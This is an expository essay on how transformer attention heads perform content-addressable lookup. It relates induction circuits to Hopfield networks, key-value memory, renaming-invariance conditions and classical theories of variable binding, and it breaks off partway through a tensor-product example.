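# Content-addressable lookup and content-independent operation in attention circuits

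## How attention looks things up by content

A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, uses attention to move information from one place in a text to another. It does this with units called attention heads. Each head compares a search vector with a vector for each earlier piece of the text, and retrieves information mainly from the pieces that match best. Engineers call this kind of memory content-addressable, because a search finds a stored item by its content.

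Some of the best-studied attention heads continue repeated patterns. If a text contains A followed by B, and A then comes up again, the induction circuit, a pair of heads in successive layers, makes the model predict B. Researchers often describe the circuit as doing the same thing whatever A and B are, so some of them count it as a form of variable binding, in which the circuit would treat B much as a program treats the current value of x. The circuit has to use the text's content to find its target, yet on this description its operation does not depend on content. "Content" may mean different things in these two claims.

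### The parts of an attention head

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers called the token's embedding. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the rest of the model in terms of a residual stream, a vector at each position that starts as the embedding. Every component in every layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each possible next token.

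A mask stops a head from looking at later text, but apart from that, attention on its own loses the order of the sentence, as *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) points out. Designers therefore add position information, either to the embeddings or inside the heads.

A head computes three vectors at each position by multiplying the residual stream with three learned matrices. The results are a query, a key and a value. The head then combines them as follows:

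softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are tables that hold the queries, keys and values, one row per position. The product QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of positions. Each score is the dot product of one position's query and the other's key, and it is large when the two vectors point in similar directions. Dot products tend to grow with d, the number of entries in a query or key vector, and dividing by √d offsets that growth. Softmax turns each query's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. Multiplying the weights by V gives a weighted average of the value vectors for each query.

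Suppose a query scores 4, 1 and 0 against three earlier tokens. The exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so the first token gets 94 per cent of the weight and its value makes up nearly all of the result. The head passes this result through one more matrix and adds it to the residual stream at the query's position.

The query is the cue for the lookup, and the values carry the information retrieved. Ferrando and colleagues group the query and key matrices as the QK circuit, which determines which positions the head attends to, and the value and output matrices as the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from those positions.

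### Two ways of addressing a memory

In an ordinary computer's main memory, by contrast, a program supplies an address and the memory returns whatever it holds there. *Content-addressable memories as a computing primitive for today's AI and beyond* (Manea, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes content-addressable hardware as the inverse. The user supplies a pattern, and the device compares it with all the stored keys in parallel and returns a match or a similarity score, which it can translate into an address. Such chips have existed since the 1970s, and network equipment uses them for routing.

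| | Location-addressed lookup | Content-addressable lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | An address | A pattern, which may be incomplete |
| Selection | Go to the address without inspecting what is there | Compare the cue with the stored keys and favour the closest |
| Result | The value at that address | The matching entry, its address, or a value stored with it |
| Effect of overwriting the item | Same place, new value | Possibly a different place, because the match has changed |

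The table's columns compare a memory that finds a value from an address with one that finds an address from a value, and its rows show the disadvantages of each. An address with one wrong digit leads to another location, whose contents may be unrelated to the intended item. A pattern with one wrong element will often still resemble the intended item more than any other, which is why Manea and colleagues stress recall from noisy or partial data. However, a program that reads by address can read slot 7 regardless of what another program has stored there. A content-addressable memory does not allow this, because the stored content determines which location is selected.

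### From completing patterns to attention

*Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) presents the classic neural model of content-addressable memory. The network recovers an entire stored memory from any sufficiently large part of it.

In the notation of *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (2024), the network's state is a vector q whose entries are +1 or −1, and a matrix W holds the strengths of the connections between units. To store patterns x₁, x₂ and so on, each entry of W is set to the product of the two corresponding entries of a pattern, summed over all the patterns. The network then repeatedly replaces q with the signs of Wq. Each step lowers the energy, −½ qᵀWq, or leaves it unchanged, until q stops changing, ideally at a stored pattern.

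A case with four units shows why this works. Store the single pattern (+1, +1, −1, −1) and present the damaged version (+1, +1, −1, +1). Three entries agree and one does not, so the dot product of the two is 2. Multiplying the damaged version by W gives the stored pattern times this dot product, (2, 2, −2, −2), and taking the signs restores the original. With several patterns in store, Wq is the sum of all of them, each multiplied by its similarity to the cue. If one pattern is much more similar than the rest, it wins. (Hopfield's own network updated its units one at a time, which changes the route but not the idea.)

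Too many patterns, however, spoil the sum, since the small similarities of the wrong patterns add up. A classical network of d units holds only about 0.138d patterns even with some tolerance for error, according to the figures that Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, collect from earlier work. That is about 14 patterns for 100 units. Later designs made the similarity count for more than in proportion, first through powers and then through an exponential, which raised the capacity to 2^(d/2) for binary patterns. Ramsauer and colleagues extended the exponential version to patterns of arbitrary real numbers and obtained this update:

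new state = X softmax(β Xᵀ · old state)

The columns of X are the stored patterns, and β sets how strongly the softmax weights the best match over the others. When β is 1/√d, the update is the weighting step of attention, with the old state as the query and the stored patterns as the keys. A transformer runs each layer only once, but one update is usually enough if the patterns are well separated.

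*Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* states the equivalence for a single head whose projection matrices are all the identity, so that the same vectors serve as queries, keys and values. Ramsauer and colleagues allow for projections, but the values in their derivation are still a function of the keys, and they have to substitute an independent value matrix to arrive at the transformer. The comparison with the brain is looser still, and *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) classes it as a functional analogy, not the adoption of a biological mechanism. The result does establish that a head performs associative retrieval in a precise sense. The memories are the keys of the current text, which the model computes afresh for each input, not facts it learned in training.

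### Searching with one vector, returning another

The induction pattern depends on the independent value matrix. A Hopfield memory that stores single tokens can return only the token that matched, but a circuit that has just read A must retrieve the token that followed the earlier A.

In *Key-value memory in the brain*, Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025) trace key-value memories back to Teuvo Kohonen's correlation matrix memory. For each item, that model adds the product of a key vector and a value vector to a matrix. Multiplying the matrix by a query then returns the sum of all the values, each weighted by how well its key matches the query. Attention does the same but applies a softmax to the weights, and a Hopfield network is the special case in which keys and values are identical. Gershman et al. compare a key-value memory to a book with an index, where an index entry only helps the reader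 find a subject and the page it points to explains it.

Keys have to be easy to tell apart, while values have to preserve the information the rest of the system needs, and training can shape each kind of vector for its job. Gershman and colleagues illustrate this with a very small simulation in which every stored event belonged to one of two classes and had a two-dimensional key and a two-dimensional value. After training, the keys of the two classes had moved into opposite quadrants of the plane, where a dot product separates them easily. The values had settled near (0, 1) and (1, 0), the features that the task required as output. The simulation is too simple to show how far keys and values specialise in real models or brains.

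Keys that are too similar interfere with each other. In the example above, the best match scored 4 and the next 1. If the second key were more like the first and scored 3.8, the weights would be about 54 and 45 per cent, and the head would return a blend of the two values that may match neither. Ramsauer and colleagues measure the separation of a pattern as its dot product with itself minus its largest dot product with any other pattern. For a cue close enough to its target, their bound on the retrieval error shrinks exponentially as this separation grows. When several patterns are close together, the network settles near their average. This is not always a fault, since in their analysis of trained transformers, heads in the first layers mostly averaged over everything, and heads in higher layers over subsets.

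Human memory seems to have the same problem. Gershman and colleagues review evidence that forgetting is largely a failure to find memories that are still there. In one series of experiments, people were worse at recalling an earlier list of words when that list was longer, but the length of the list they had seen since made no difference. Interference among items in the same list fits this result better than new items displacing old ones.

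Their use of "address" for keys can be misleading, though, because a computer's address does not depend on the item stored there. An attention head computes a key from the residual stream at the item's position, so the key usually depends on what the item is, and changing the item can change whether the head finds it. Gershman and colleagues also discuss sparse distributed memory, an intermediate design in which the keys are random, so similar keys do not lead to similar values. This makes it close to ordinary computer memory.

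### What softmax adds

*A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) separates the question of how many items a head can tell apart from the question of storage, and treats the total size of the key and query vectors as a budget for addressing. Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*, answer the first question for a task that resembles a noisy version of the induction pattern. The model reads a stream of inputs, each labelled with one of R keys. To predict the next response, it has to use the most recent input with the same key. The keys arrive in random order, so the distance back to that input varies.

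The keys are deliberately compact. Each has only about log R dimensions, too few for all R keys to be at right angles, but the dot product of any two is less than a third, compared with 1 for a key with itself. Softmax can suppress the effect of this overlap. With 128 keys and all scores multiplied by 15, the right key scores 15 and every wrong one less than 5. Each wrong key therefore gets less than e⁻¹⁰ of the right key's weight, and all 127 together get less than one per cent. Without softmax, the weights are the scores themselves, so multiplying them by 15 doesn't change their proportions, and the overlaps add up much as they do in a classical Hopfield network.

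Arda and colleagues prove theorems about this contrast in terms of regret, a model's total error beyond that of the best possible predictor. For attention without softmax, at any fixed number of layers, regret grows in proportion to the length of the stream, regardless of head width or context length. With two layers of softmax attention, it grows only as the square root of the stream's length. They also study state-space models, which compress the past into a state of fixed size instead of keeping every token available. To keep the candidates distinct within that state, these models need a number of dimensions roughly proportional to R, while softmax attention needs about log R.

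The theorems concern simplified models and a regression task, and the bound for state-space models covers only those whose selective gating is in the first layer. Experiments with more realistic two-layer models are consistent with the theorems. As the number of keys rose from 8 to 128, the total head width a transformer needed to do well stayed between 10 and 24, while the width needed by Mamba-2, a state-space model, grew rapidly.

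### Content and position in one memory

A neural network can use both kinds of addressing. *Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014), from Google DeepMind, introduced the Neural Turing Machine, a network that learns to read and write a separate memory. To look something up by content, it emits a key, compares the key with each memory row and applies a softmax to the similarities, much as attention does. To look something up by location, it shifts its current focus by one or more rows. A learned gate sets the mixture of the new content match and the previous focus, so the machine can search by content alone, search and then step to a neighbouring row, or step onwards from its previous position.

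Graves and colleagues included both content-based and location-based addressing because some tasks use variables whose values are arbitrary. A procedure that multiplies x by y has to work for any two numbers, so it can't find them by searching for particular values and needs a name or location for each. Graves and colleagues therefore say that such variables are "addressed by location, not by content". They also grant that content-based addressing is strictly more general, since a memory row can include its own location as part of its content. In their experiments, however, a built-in shift proved essential for some forms of generalisation.

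One of those experiments resembles the induction pattern. The machine received a list of items, each made of three random six-bit vectors, then received one of the items again and had to produce the next one. It reached almost zero error after about 30,000 training episodes. An LSTM, a standard recurrent network without a separate memory, had not reached that level after a million. The version with the simpler controller also handled lists of up to 12 items almost perfectly after training on at most 6. Graves and colleagues examined the memory and found that the machine stored a compressed summary of each item, used a content match to find the summary of the repeated one, and shifted its focus by one row to reach the item that followed. DeepMind's 2016 successor, the Differentiable Neural Computer, kept the content match but replaced the shifts with a record of the order in which it had written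 to its memory.

*Dynamic Neural Turing Machine with Soft and Hard Addressing Schemes* (2016) divides each memory cell into a learned address vector and a content vector. Transformers do something similar when they mix position information into queries and keys. The most common method today, rotary position embedding, rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position in the text. *Why Any-Order Autoregressive Models Need Two-Stream Attention* (2026) explains that the dot product of a rotated query and key depends on the original vectors and the difference between the two rotation angles. The attention score therefore reflects both what a token is and how far back it is.

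Heads differ in how much they rely on content and position. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) studies the first layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model that adds position to the embeddings, and splits each key into a position part and a content part. Some heads favour nearby positions, some have attention that decays slowly with distance, and some treat all distances about equally. These preferences depend only weakly on the current token.

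*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) describes a head that, by contrast, relies more on content than on position. It helps a model with bracket sequences by looking for the opening bracket that is still unmatched. Of the 256 coordinates in its queries and keys, 64 are rotated to encode position and 192 are not. The head's strongest attention fell on the correct opening bracket in 17.57 per cent of cases with all the coordinates, 15.27 per cent with only the unrotated ones, and 0.041 per cent with only the rotated ones. The unrotated coordinates might still carry traces of position from earlier layers, so a second test, which held position constant, gives better evidence. It replaced the key at the correct position with one from the same position in another sequence, which had a different type of bracket there. Average attention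 to that position fell from 0.1833 to 0.0632, a drop of 65.5 per cent. Content clearly matters to this head, although its strongest attention usually misses the correct bracket.

A single score combines content and position, so it may be hard for a head to use one without the other. Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2025) argue in *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding* that rotary embeddings entangle the two. Their alternative separates them and did far better on a test that required lookup by position alone or content alone.

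A single attention head also has no counterpart to the Neural Turing Machine's final shift, which moves from the matching item to its neighbour. Transformers can make up for this with depth. Arda and colleagues' task has a variant where the relevant input is always a fixed number of steps back. One layer of attention without softmax fails at this variant at any width, and a one-layer transformer with softmax stayed near the baseline in their tests. Two layers can solve it. The first uses position to bring the earlier input to where the model needs it, and the second works on the combined result. The induction circuit's first head also uses position, to look one token back, and its second head searches by content.

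## What it means for an operation to be blind to content

A spreadsheet's lookup function takes a name, finds that name in one column, and returns the phone number beside it. It retrieves by content, since it has to inspect the cells to find the right row. It is also independent of content, since it works the same way for every name. If someone replaced each name with its own code word, looking up the code word would return the same number. An operation can have both properties because "retrieves by content" describes how it selects an item, while "independent of content" describes whether it treats all items alike.

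Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, formally define two ways an attention head can select. A head acts positionally on a text if each earlier place keeps its attention score when the items are shuffled among the places. It acts symbolically if each item keeps its score wherever it moves. No head can do both unless it attends to everything equally. Suppose "dax" is in the first place and "wug" is in the second, and the two words swap. If the head is both symbolic and positional, "dax" keeps its own score but must also have the score "wug" had in the second place. The two words therefore had equal scores from the start, and the same argument applies to every other pair. Urrutia and colleagues also prove an approximate version, in which the variance of the scores can't exceed the sum of the mean squared departures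 from the two definitions.

A symbolic head does not have to treat all items alike. A head that always attends to the word "not", wherever it appears, is as symbolic as one that attends to an earlier copy of the current word.

### Shea's distinction

In *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea (2021) calls a step content-specific if it is "faithful to content only because of the specific contents represented at input and output". A step is faithful to content if it leads from truths to truths, at least often enough to be useful.

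Someone might infer "Fido barks" directly from "Fido is a dog", without calling up the general belief that dogs bark. This step usually gives the right answer, but only because dogs bark, and it doesn't help in drawing conclusions about a parrot. Shea contrasts it with the inference from "all sparrows fly" and "Abe is a sparrow" to "Abe flies", which works just as well with "robin" in place of "sparrow". The inference is about sparrows, but its reliability doesn't depend on anything about them, so it is non-content-specific. In Shea's view, a network that labels pictures mostly takes steps like the one about Fido, because knowing which patterns to label "train" is almost no help in knowing which to label "cherry".

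The same conclusion can come from either kind of step. If a thinker does call up "dogs bark" and applies it to Fido, the inference has the same form as the one about Abe. *Concepts at the Interface* (Shea, 2024) cites a reading experiment by Lea, Mulligan and Walton that suggests how to tell the two apart. Participants read that Nathan, a best man, could give his speech only if he arrived before the food, and then that he got back halfway through the meal. A later sentence praised his speech. Readers slowed down there, a sign that they had noticed the contradiction, only if they had read the condition recently or a cue had reminded them of it. They also slowed down when a porcelain vase was intact after an angry husband had thrown it against a wall, and for this they needed no such premise. The vase result fits a built-in expectation about porcelain, although readers may also have pictured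 the impact. Shea would count both processes as content-specific.

The first definition needs a qualification, because even the sparrow inference fails if "all" becomes "some". In the book, Shea therefore makes an exception for what he calls broadly-logical terms, such as "all", "and" and "if … then". He now calls a step content-general, rather than non-content-specific, if its faithfulness depends on the content of no other terms. He also treats the distinction as a matter of degree. Approximate mental arithmetic works for both apples and people, but only because the representations stand for quantities. Expecting the next case to resemble all the observed ones works for most everyday properties, though philosophers have constructed some for which it fails.

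### Why variables and memory are optional

Shea presents his category as broader than variable binding. The sparrow inference is about Abe and sparrows throughout, with no placeholder standing in for them. Algebra, by contrast, does use a variable. In Shea's example, we can infer from (x − 1)² = x² − 2x + 1 that 2x = x² + 1 − (x − 1)² without deciding what x is. He draws the same contrast with family trees. A tree of the Romanovs made from portraits can show anybody in the role of parent, but each portrait depicts a particular person, whereas Darwin's notebook sketch of branching species leaves the species open.

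A logician can write the sparrow inference with letters: all F are G, a is F, therefore a is G. Shea argues that such a schema may describe what a system does without being stored anywhere in it. Evidence that an operation treats all items alike is therefore not yet evidence that it uses variables. Using variables also doesn't guarantee that an operation is general. A mental module for detecting cheats could use variables that range only over people and their social exchanges, and its steps would be content-specific.

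Explicit memory and content-independent operation also need not occur together. An LSTM keeps a temporary record of past states, but Shea argues that it uses this record as one more content-specific input. Conversely, a system could apply a general procedure to whatever it currently perceives without storing anything.

Content-addressable lookup and content-independent operation work well together, and Shea's main example combines them. Some game-playing networks record each situation they encounter, the action they took and the reward that followed. Such a network compares each new screen with the stored ones, then estimates the value of each possible action by averaging the rewards recorded in similar situations, with more weight on closer matches. This is retrieval by content, much like attention, but Shea counts it as non-content-specific. The network performs the same calculation on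 every stored episode, whatever the current screen shows. Another of his examples is the Differentiable Neural Computer.

His verdict applies better to the comparison than to the whole system. Similarity is a good guide to reward only if situations that call for the same action have similar vectors, and in these systems a second network learns from the rewards how to arrange the vectors. So the comparison, though general, depends on an encoding that is probably content-specific.

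Shea also restricts the distinction to patterns of activity that represent something. Without this restriction, every neural network's operations would count as non-content-specific, because the network multiplies and adds in the same way for all inputs. An attention head, for example, applies the same matrices to every token even if it has learned to respond only to "not". Shea mentions evidence that some parts of transformers specialise in relatively non-content-specific operations, such as tracking which expressions refer to the same thing. The debate about induction heads is partly about whether they belong in this group.

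### The renaming condition

Mathematics offers a way to make "treats all items alike" exact. Let x be a sequence of words, f an operation on sequences, and p a permutation of the vocabulary, which gives every word a new name and never gives two words the same one. The operation is content-independent if, for every permutation p,

f(p(x)) = p(f(x))

For an operation to be blind to content, renaming the words and then applying the operation has to give the same result as applying the operation and then renaming its output. This is a mathematical version of Shea's idea, not his own wording. Shea compares his account with a proposal from logic, that an operation is logical if permuting the objects under discussion makes no difference to it. He doesn't adopt that proposal, because his own distinction allows for intermediate cases.

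The condition requires the output to change along with the names. An operation that ignores the sequence and always answers "wug" fails, because after a renaming it should answer with the new name for "wug".

Few useful operations could meet the condition if every word could be renamed. *Names Don't Matter* (Işık and Li, 2026) therefore divides the vocabulary into interchangeable tokens, such as the names of variables in a formula, and tokens with a fixed meaning, such as "+". The paper proves that a modified transformer meets the condition for all renamings of the interchangeable tokens. The transformer runs one copy of its computation for each of these tokens, with the same weights in every copy, so a renaming only changes the order of the copies. Holding "+" fixed serves the same purpose as Shea's exception for "all" and "and".

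For models that only partly meet the condition, Işık and Li use a score called alpha-covariance. The tester gives the model P renamed versions of one problem, reverses the renaming in each answer, and counts the distinct answers, U. The score is 1 − (U − 1)/(P − 1). With five versions, it is 1 if all the answers agree, 0.75 if there are two different answers, and 0 if there are five. The score measures only consistency, so a model that makes the same mistake under every renaming also scores 1.

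A test that renames words to check whether an operation is blind to content must leave the model's weights unchanged. *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) includes a lemma showing that if someone renames the words in a text and reorders the model's embedding and output tables to match, any transformer's predictions carry over exactly. Even a model that had merely memorised "wug" after "dax" would then pass, because the reordering would rewrite what it had memorised.

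### Where the condition and Shea's notion differ

Huang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023), in *Lexinvariant Language Models*, built a language model that meets the renaming condition but seems to rely on content-specific steps. In principle it gives "a big banana" and "e cop cekeke" the same probability, because one is a renaming of the other. Huang and colleagues achieved this by assigning each character a new random vector for every text, so that the model can't know in advance which symbol is which. (Strictly, the condition holds for the model's average over these random vectors.)

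The model still learned to predict text well. After 511 characters its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options it was choosing between, was 3.38, compared with 2.00 for an ordinary model. It seems to have done this by deciphering the text. A small network trained to read the model's internal state recovered the key of a substitution cipher, with an average precision of 99.6 per cent near the end of the text. Once a model knows which symbol stands for q, it can expect the symbol for u to follow. This expectation is right only because of English spelling, so the step is content-specific on Shea's definition. The renaming condition compares the inputs and outputs of the whole model, whereas Shea's definition applies to each step inside it.

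The similarity search that Shea counts as non-content-specific can fail the condition. Suppose a memory links "dog" to "bone" and "teapot" to "tea", and the cue is "wolf". The vector for "dog" is closer to that for "wolf", so the search returns "bone". Swapping the words "dog" and "teapot" makes the memory link "teapot" to "bone" and "dog" to "tea". The condition still requires "bone", because the swap doesn't change that word, but the search selects "dog" again and returns "tea". A search for exact matches doesn't have this weakness. An attention head compares vectors by their dot product, so it can meet the condition only to the extent that its scores depend on whether two tokens are the same and not on whether they are related.

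The condition also does not require correctness. An operation that copies the item two places back meets the condition on any text, even where the copy is useless as a prediction. Shea's definition, by contrast, applies only where a step can be correct or incorrect.

### Three operations on one sequence

A vocabulary has four invented words, "dax", "wug", "fep" and "zup", and the sequence so far is "dax wug fep dax". The last word is the current item, and the task is to predict the next one. Three different operations output "wug". The first copies the item two places back. The second finds the most recent earlier match of the current item and copies the item after it. The third always outputs "wug" when the current item is "dax" and outputs nothing for any other item.

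Three tests show the differences. The first renames everything consistently, here by swapping "dax" with "fep" and "wug" with "zup". The second changes only the cue, the final "dax", to "wug". The third changes only the payload, the item that a lookup returns, by replacing the "wug" in second place with "zup".

| Operation | Original: dax wug fep dax | Everything renamed: fep zup dax fep | Only the cue changed: dax wug fep wug | Only the payload changed: dax zup fep dax |
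|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the item two places back | wug | zup | wug | zup |
| Find the earlier match and copy its successor | wug | zup | fep | zup |
| Always answer "wug" to "dax" | wug | no answer | no answer | wug |

Renaming exposes the memorised answer, which stays the same when the correct result becomes "zup". Copying by place and copying by match both return "zup", so renaming can't separate them, but changing the cue can. The operation that copies by place ignores the cue and still returns "wug", while the one that searches for a match now finds "wug" in the second place and returns "fep". When only the payload changes, both copying operations return the new word and the memorised answer stays the same.

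A single renaming can fail to reveal a memorised answer. If the tester swaps only "fep" and "zup", the sequence becomes "dax wug zup dax", and "wug" is still correct. The condition therefore covers every permutation, though experiments can usually try only a sample.

Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, found operations similar to the two copying operations in small transformers trained on puzzles. In one puzzle, each number is how many places the model must step back, and the model keeps stepping until it reaches a letter. In the other, the items are pairs, and the model moves from each pair to an earlier one whose first letter matches the current pair's second letter. Accuracy peaked only once the heads had become almost purely positional or symbolic. The number puzzle required both types of head, while the letter puzzle required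 only symbolic heads.

The step for the number puzzle, in the idealised form that Urrutia and colleagues give it, selects by position but still depends on content. A "2" sends it back two places, and it copies the item there only if that item is a letter. Swapping "2" and "3" throughout the text would change where the step goes, so it meets the renaming condition only if the numbers keep their names and letters are exchanged with other letters. The step for the letter puzzle just compares letters and always copies the matching pair, so consistently renaming the letters doesn't change how it works.

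### Three grades of blindness

An operation can be blind to only the payload. For example, a program might read forms by finding the label "Name:" and copying whatever comes next. It can copy a name it has never processed before, but if the forms say "Nom:" instead, it finds nothing. The equivalent in the invented vocabulary is a rule that applies only when the current item is "dax" and copies whatever followed the previous "dax". This rule returns "zup" when the payload changes to "zup", but gives no answer after the full renaming. A test that varies only the payload would make the rule look fully general.

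An operation that finds a match and copies the item after it is blind to which item is matched, but not to whether two items are the same. If "zup" replaces both occurrences of "dax", the operation still answers "wug", but if "zup" replaces only one, there is no match. The renaming condition allows exactly this much sensitivity. A permutation never merges two words or splits one, so it preserves the pattern of repeats. Any two sequences with the same length and pattern of repeats are also renamings of each other, so an operation that copies from the sequence and meets the condition must choose corresponding items in both. Its choice can depend on position and on which places hold the same word, but on nothing else about the words.

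The highest grade is blindness to all stored content, which copying the item two places back achieves. The stored items don't affect where this operation looks, though it still outputs whatever it finds there. The condition for this grade is stricter because f(g(x)) = g(f(x)) must hold for every replacement of words g, including those that turn different words into the same one. Suppose g turns "fep" into "dax", which makes the sequence "dax wug dax dax". The item two places back is still "wug", but the search for a match now stops at the "dax" in the third place and returns the "dax" after it instead of "wug", so the search fails the condition.

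For sequences of a given length, only copying from a fixed place passes this stricter test, provided the vocabulary has at least as many words as the sequence has places. Given a sequence in which every word is different, the operation must return one of those words, because a replacement could change any other word without changing the sequence. Every other sequence of that length can be made by replacing words in this one, so the operation must always copy from the same place.

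A content-addressable lookup can't meet the stricter condition, because it has to compare its cue with the stored items. Calling an attention head that searches by content "independent of content" can therefore mean at most that it doesn't matter which item is matched.

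## What classical theories of variables require of memory

A billing program might contain the line "total = price × quantity", which works for any price, including one that nobody has entered before. Computers usually keep each value at a numbered address, and the cognitive scientists who argued that the mind manipulates symbols took computers as their model. But most of their requirements for variables concern how operations treat values, rather than whether memory is addressed by location. Randy Gallistel and Adam King are the exception, because their argument depends on how a memory makes its contents available.

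### Symbols as a means of access

Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence, proposed in *Physical symbol systems* (1980) that humans belong to a broad class of physical systems that have and manipulate symbols. He and Herbert Simon had already written that an expression designates, or stands for, an object if a system that has the expression can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it (quoted in *Lecture 2 Quotes*, a course handout).

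Newell's 1980 paper describes a model system in which one basic operation assigns a symbol to an entity, such as a stored list. Any process that has the symbol can then access the list until a later assignment links the symbol to something else. The process doesn't need advance information about what the list contains.

None of this specifies how the system gets from the symbol to the list. Newell and Simon recalled that list processing, a style of programming that dates from 1956, was inspired by ordinary random access memories, which are addressed by location. These memories gave them a clear physical example of designation, but the definition of designation also covers systems that reach the object in other ways. In an excerpt that Port selected for his students in *`Physical Symbol Systems' and Human Cognition*, Newell calls the list-processing language Lisp "a close approximation to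 a pure symbol system". Port is sceptical and sees such passages as committed to a Platonic essence of information processing.

### Operations that depend on form

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) made the best-known case against connectionism, which models the mind as a network of simple units whose only memory is the strength of their connections. They define a classical theory by two claims. The first is that mental representations have parts, which can have parts of their own, and that the meaning of the whole depends on what the parts mean and how they are arranged. The second is that mental processes respond to this structure.

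Their main example is the inference from "P and Q" to "P". Whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears on a classical machine's tape, the machine writes P. The same operation takes A&B to A, and it takes (A or B or C)&(D or E or F) to (A or B or C). In a simple connectionist machine, one node stands for A&B and another for A, and activity in the first excites the second. The node for A&B has no part that stands for A, even though its label contains an "A". Each new inference of this form therefore needs its own pair of nodes and its own connection.

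The second claim requires operations to apply uniformly to everything that has a certain form, but it doesn't require memory to have addresses. Fodor and Pylyshyn say the expressions in a classical machine are the sort of thing "stored at addresses in Von Neumann machines", meaning ordinary computers, but in the same sentence they give the tape of a Turing machine as another example. A Turing machine has no numbered addresses, and its head moves one square at a time, so it may have to scan the tape for a marker to find a particular item. Fodor and Pylyshyn say that classical models derive from both kinds of machine without being committed to the details of either.

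Fodor and Pylyshyn also list common objections to the classical view, including several about memory. One is that people can recognise a word or a face among tens of thousands, which would take far too long if they searched their memories item by item as conventional computers do. Another is that brain damage rarely removes single facts, whereas a conventional computer keeps its data in an array of location-addressable registers. A third is that a computer's memory is passive, with each entry unchanged until the processor operates on it, while human memory doesn't seem to work like that. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that all the objections on their list concern either features that classical systems can do without or the way engineers happen to build them. In response to the objection about damage, they say that a classical system could use registers that spread their contents over physical space,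 and that the registers could even consist of connectionist networks. By the same reasoning, a system that retrieves by content can still be classical.

Classical theories of variables exclude systems whose behaviour comes from mechanisms "such as energy minimization" that don't respond to the structure of representations. This rules out a Hopfield network used on its own, because it settles into the nearest stored pattern whether or not the pattern has meaningful parts. The exclusion is based on this insensitivity to structure, which adding a location-addressed memory to the same kind of process would not correct.

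### Marcus and the identity function

In *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of *The Algebraic Mind*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2003; first published 2001) looks for behaviour that would show that a system operates over variables. He concentrates on functions that apply to every item in a class and give each item a different output. Memorised examples can't cover such a function, because every new input needs a new output. The simplest is the identity function, f(x) = x, which returns its input.

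Suppose the training examples are 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000, each with itself as the correct output, and the test item is 1111. People usually answer 1111. Marcus trained a network that had one input unit and one output unit for each digit, and it generally answered 1110. Both answers fit the data, since every training example ended in 0.

The network's answer follows from its training algorithm, back-propagation, which changes each connection from an input unit in proportion to that unit's activity. The last input unit was always at 0 during training, so the connections from it never changed. The algorithm also adjusts the connections into each output unit according to that unit's own error, so the network did not learn to copy the fourth digit by learning to copy the first three. Marcus found the same failure in a network that predicts the next word, which he trained on sentences such as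 "a rose is a rose" and "a lily is a lily". The network did not continue "a blicket is a" with "blicket", as people do.

Infants seem able to generalise in a way these networks could not. Marcus and his colleagues played seven-month-olds two minutes of three-word "sentences" that shared a pattern, such as "ga na ga" and "li ti li", then tested them on sentences made entirely of new words. Infants who had heard this pattern looked longer during "wo fe fe", which broke it, than during "wo fe wo", which followed it.

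Marcus calls this free generalisation, which uniform operation requires. He allows that some neural networks can meet this requirement. A network with one input unit, one output unit and a connection of strength 1 between them returns 3,252 for 3,252, even if it has only received small numbers before. Whether a network generalises this way depends on how it represents its input. If one unit's activity stands for the whole value, a single connection treats all values alike, but if several units share the value, the network has to learn each unit's part separately. *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (2021) likewise treats generalisation as dependent on how an algorithm receives its inputs and how its designers train it.

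A system can treat all items alike without having variables, as Shea's sparrow inference showed. Marcus also requires a system to distinguish variables from their instances, represent relationships between variables, bind an instance to a variable, apply its operations to any instance, and learn such relationships from examples. He thinks the network with one connection does all of this, although it never looks up an address. Its units are the variables, their current activity levels are the values, and the connection is the relationship between the variables.

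He does rule out one kind of lookup. If a table links 1 to Adam, 2 to Eve, 3 to Cain and 4 to Abel, then finding the name for a number is not an operation over variables, because the table covers only the cases that someone put in it. He objects to a finite table used in place of a general rule. A table can also hold the current values of variables, while a separate rule operates on whatever it returns.

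### Ways of holding a binding

The network with one connection has a binding only while its input lasts. Marcus therefore adds that a mind needs some way to store bindings and to change them quickly. In an example he borrows from Jackendoff and Mataric, someone who always parks in lot L parks in lot E one morning and remembers to go to lot E that evening, despite having parked there only once. Marcus suggests that the brain has registers, devices that stay in one of several stable states until something changes them. A single unit that feeds back into itself can act as one.

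Some of the other binding schemes he reviews have no separate place for each variable. In one of these, Paul Smolensky's tensor product, both variables and instances are vectors. Let the vector for John be (1, 1, 0) and the vector for the role of agent be (0, 1, 1). To bind them, the system multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other:

| | agent: 0 | agent: 1 | agent: 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
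| **John: 1** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **John: 1** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **John: 0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

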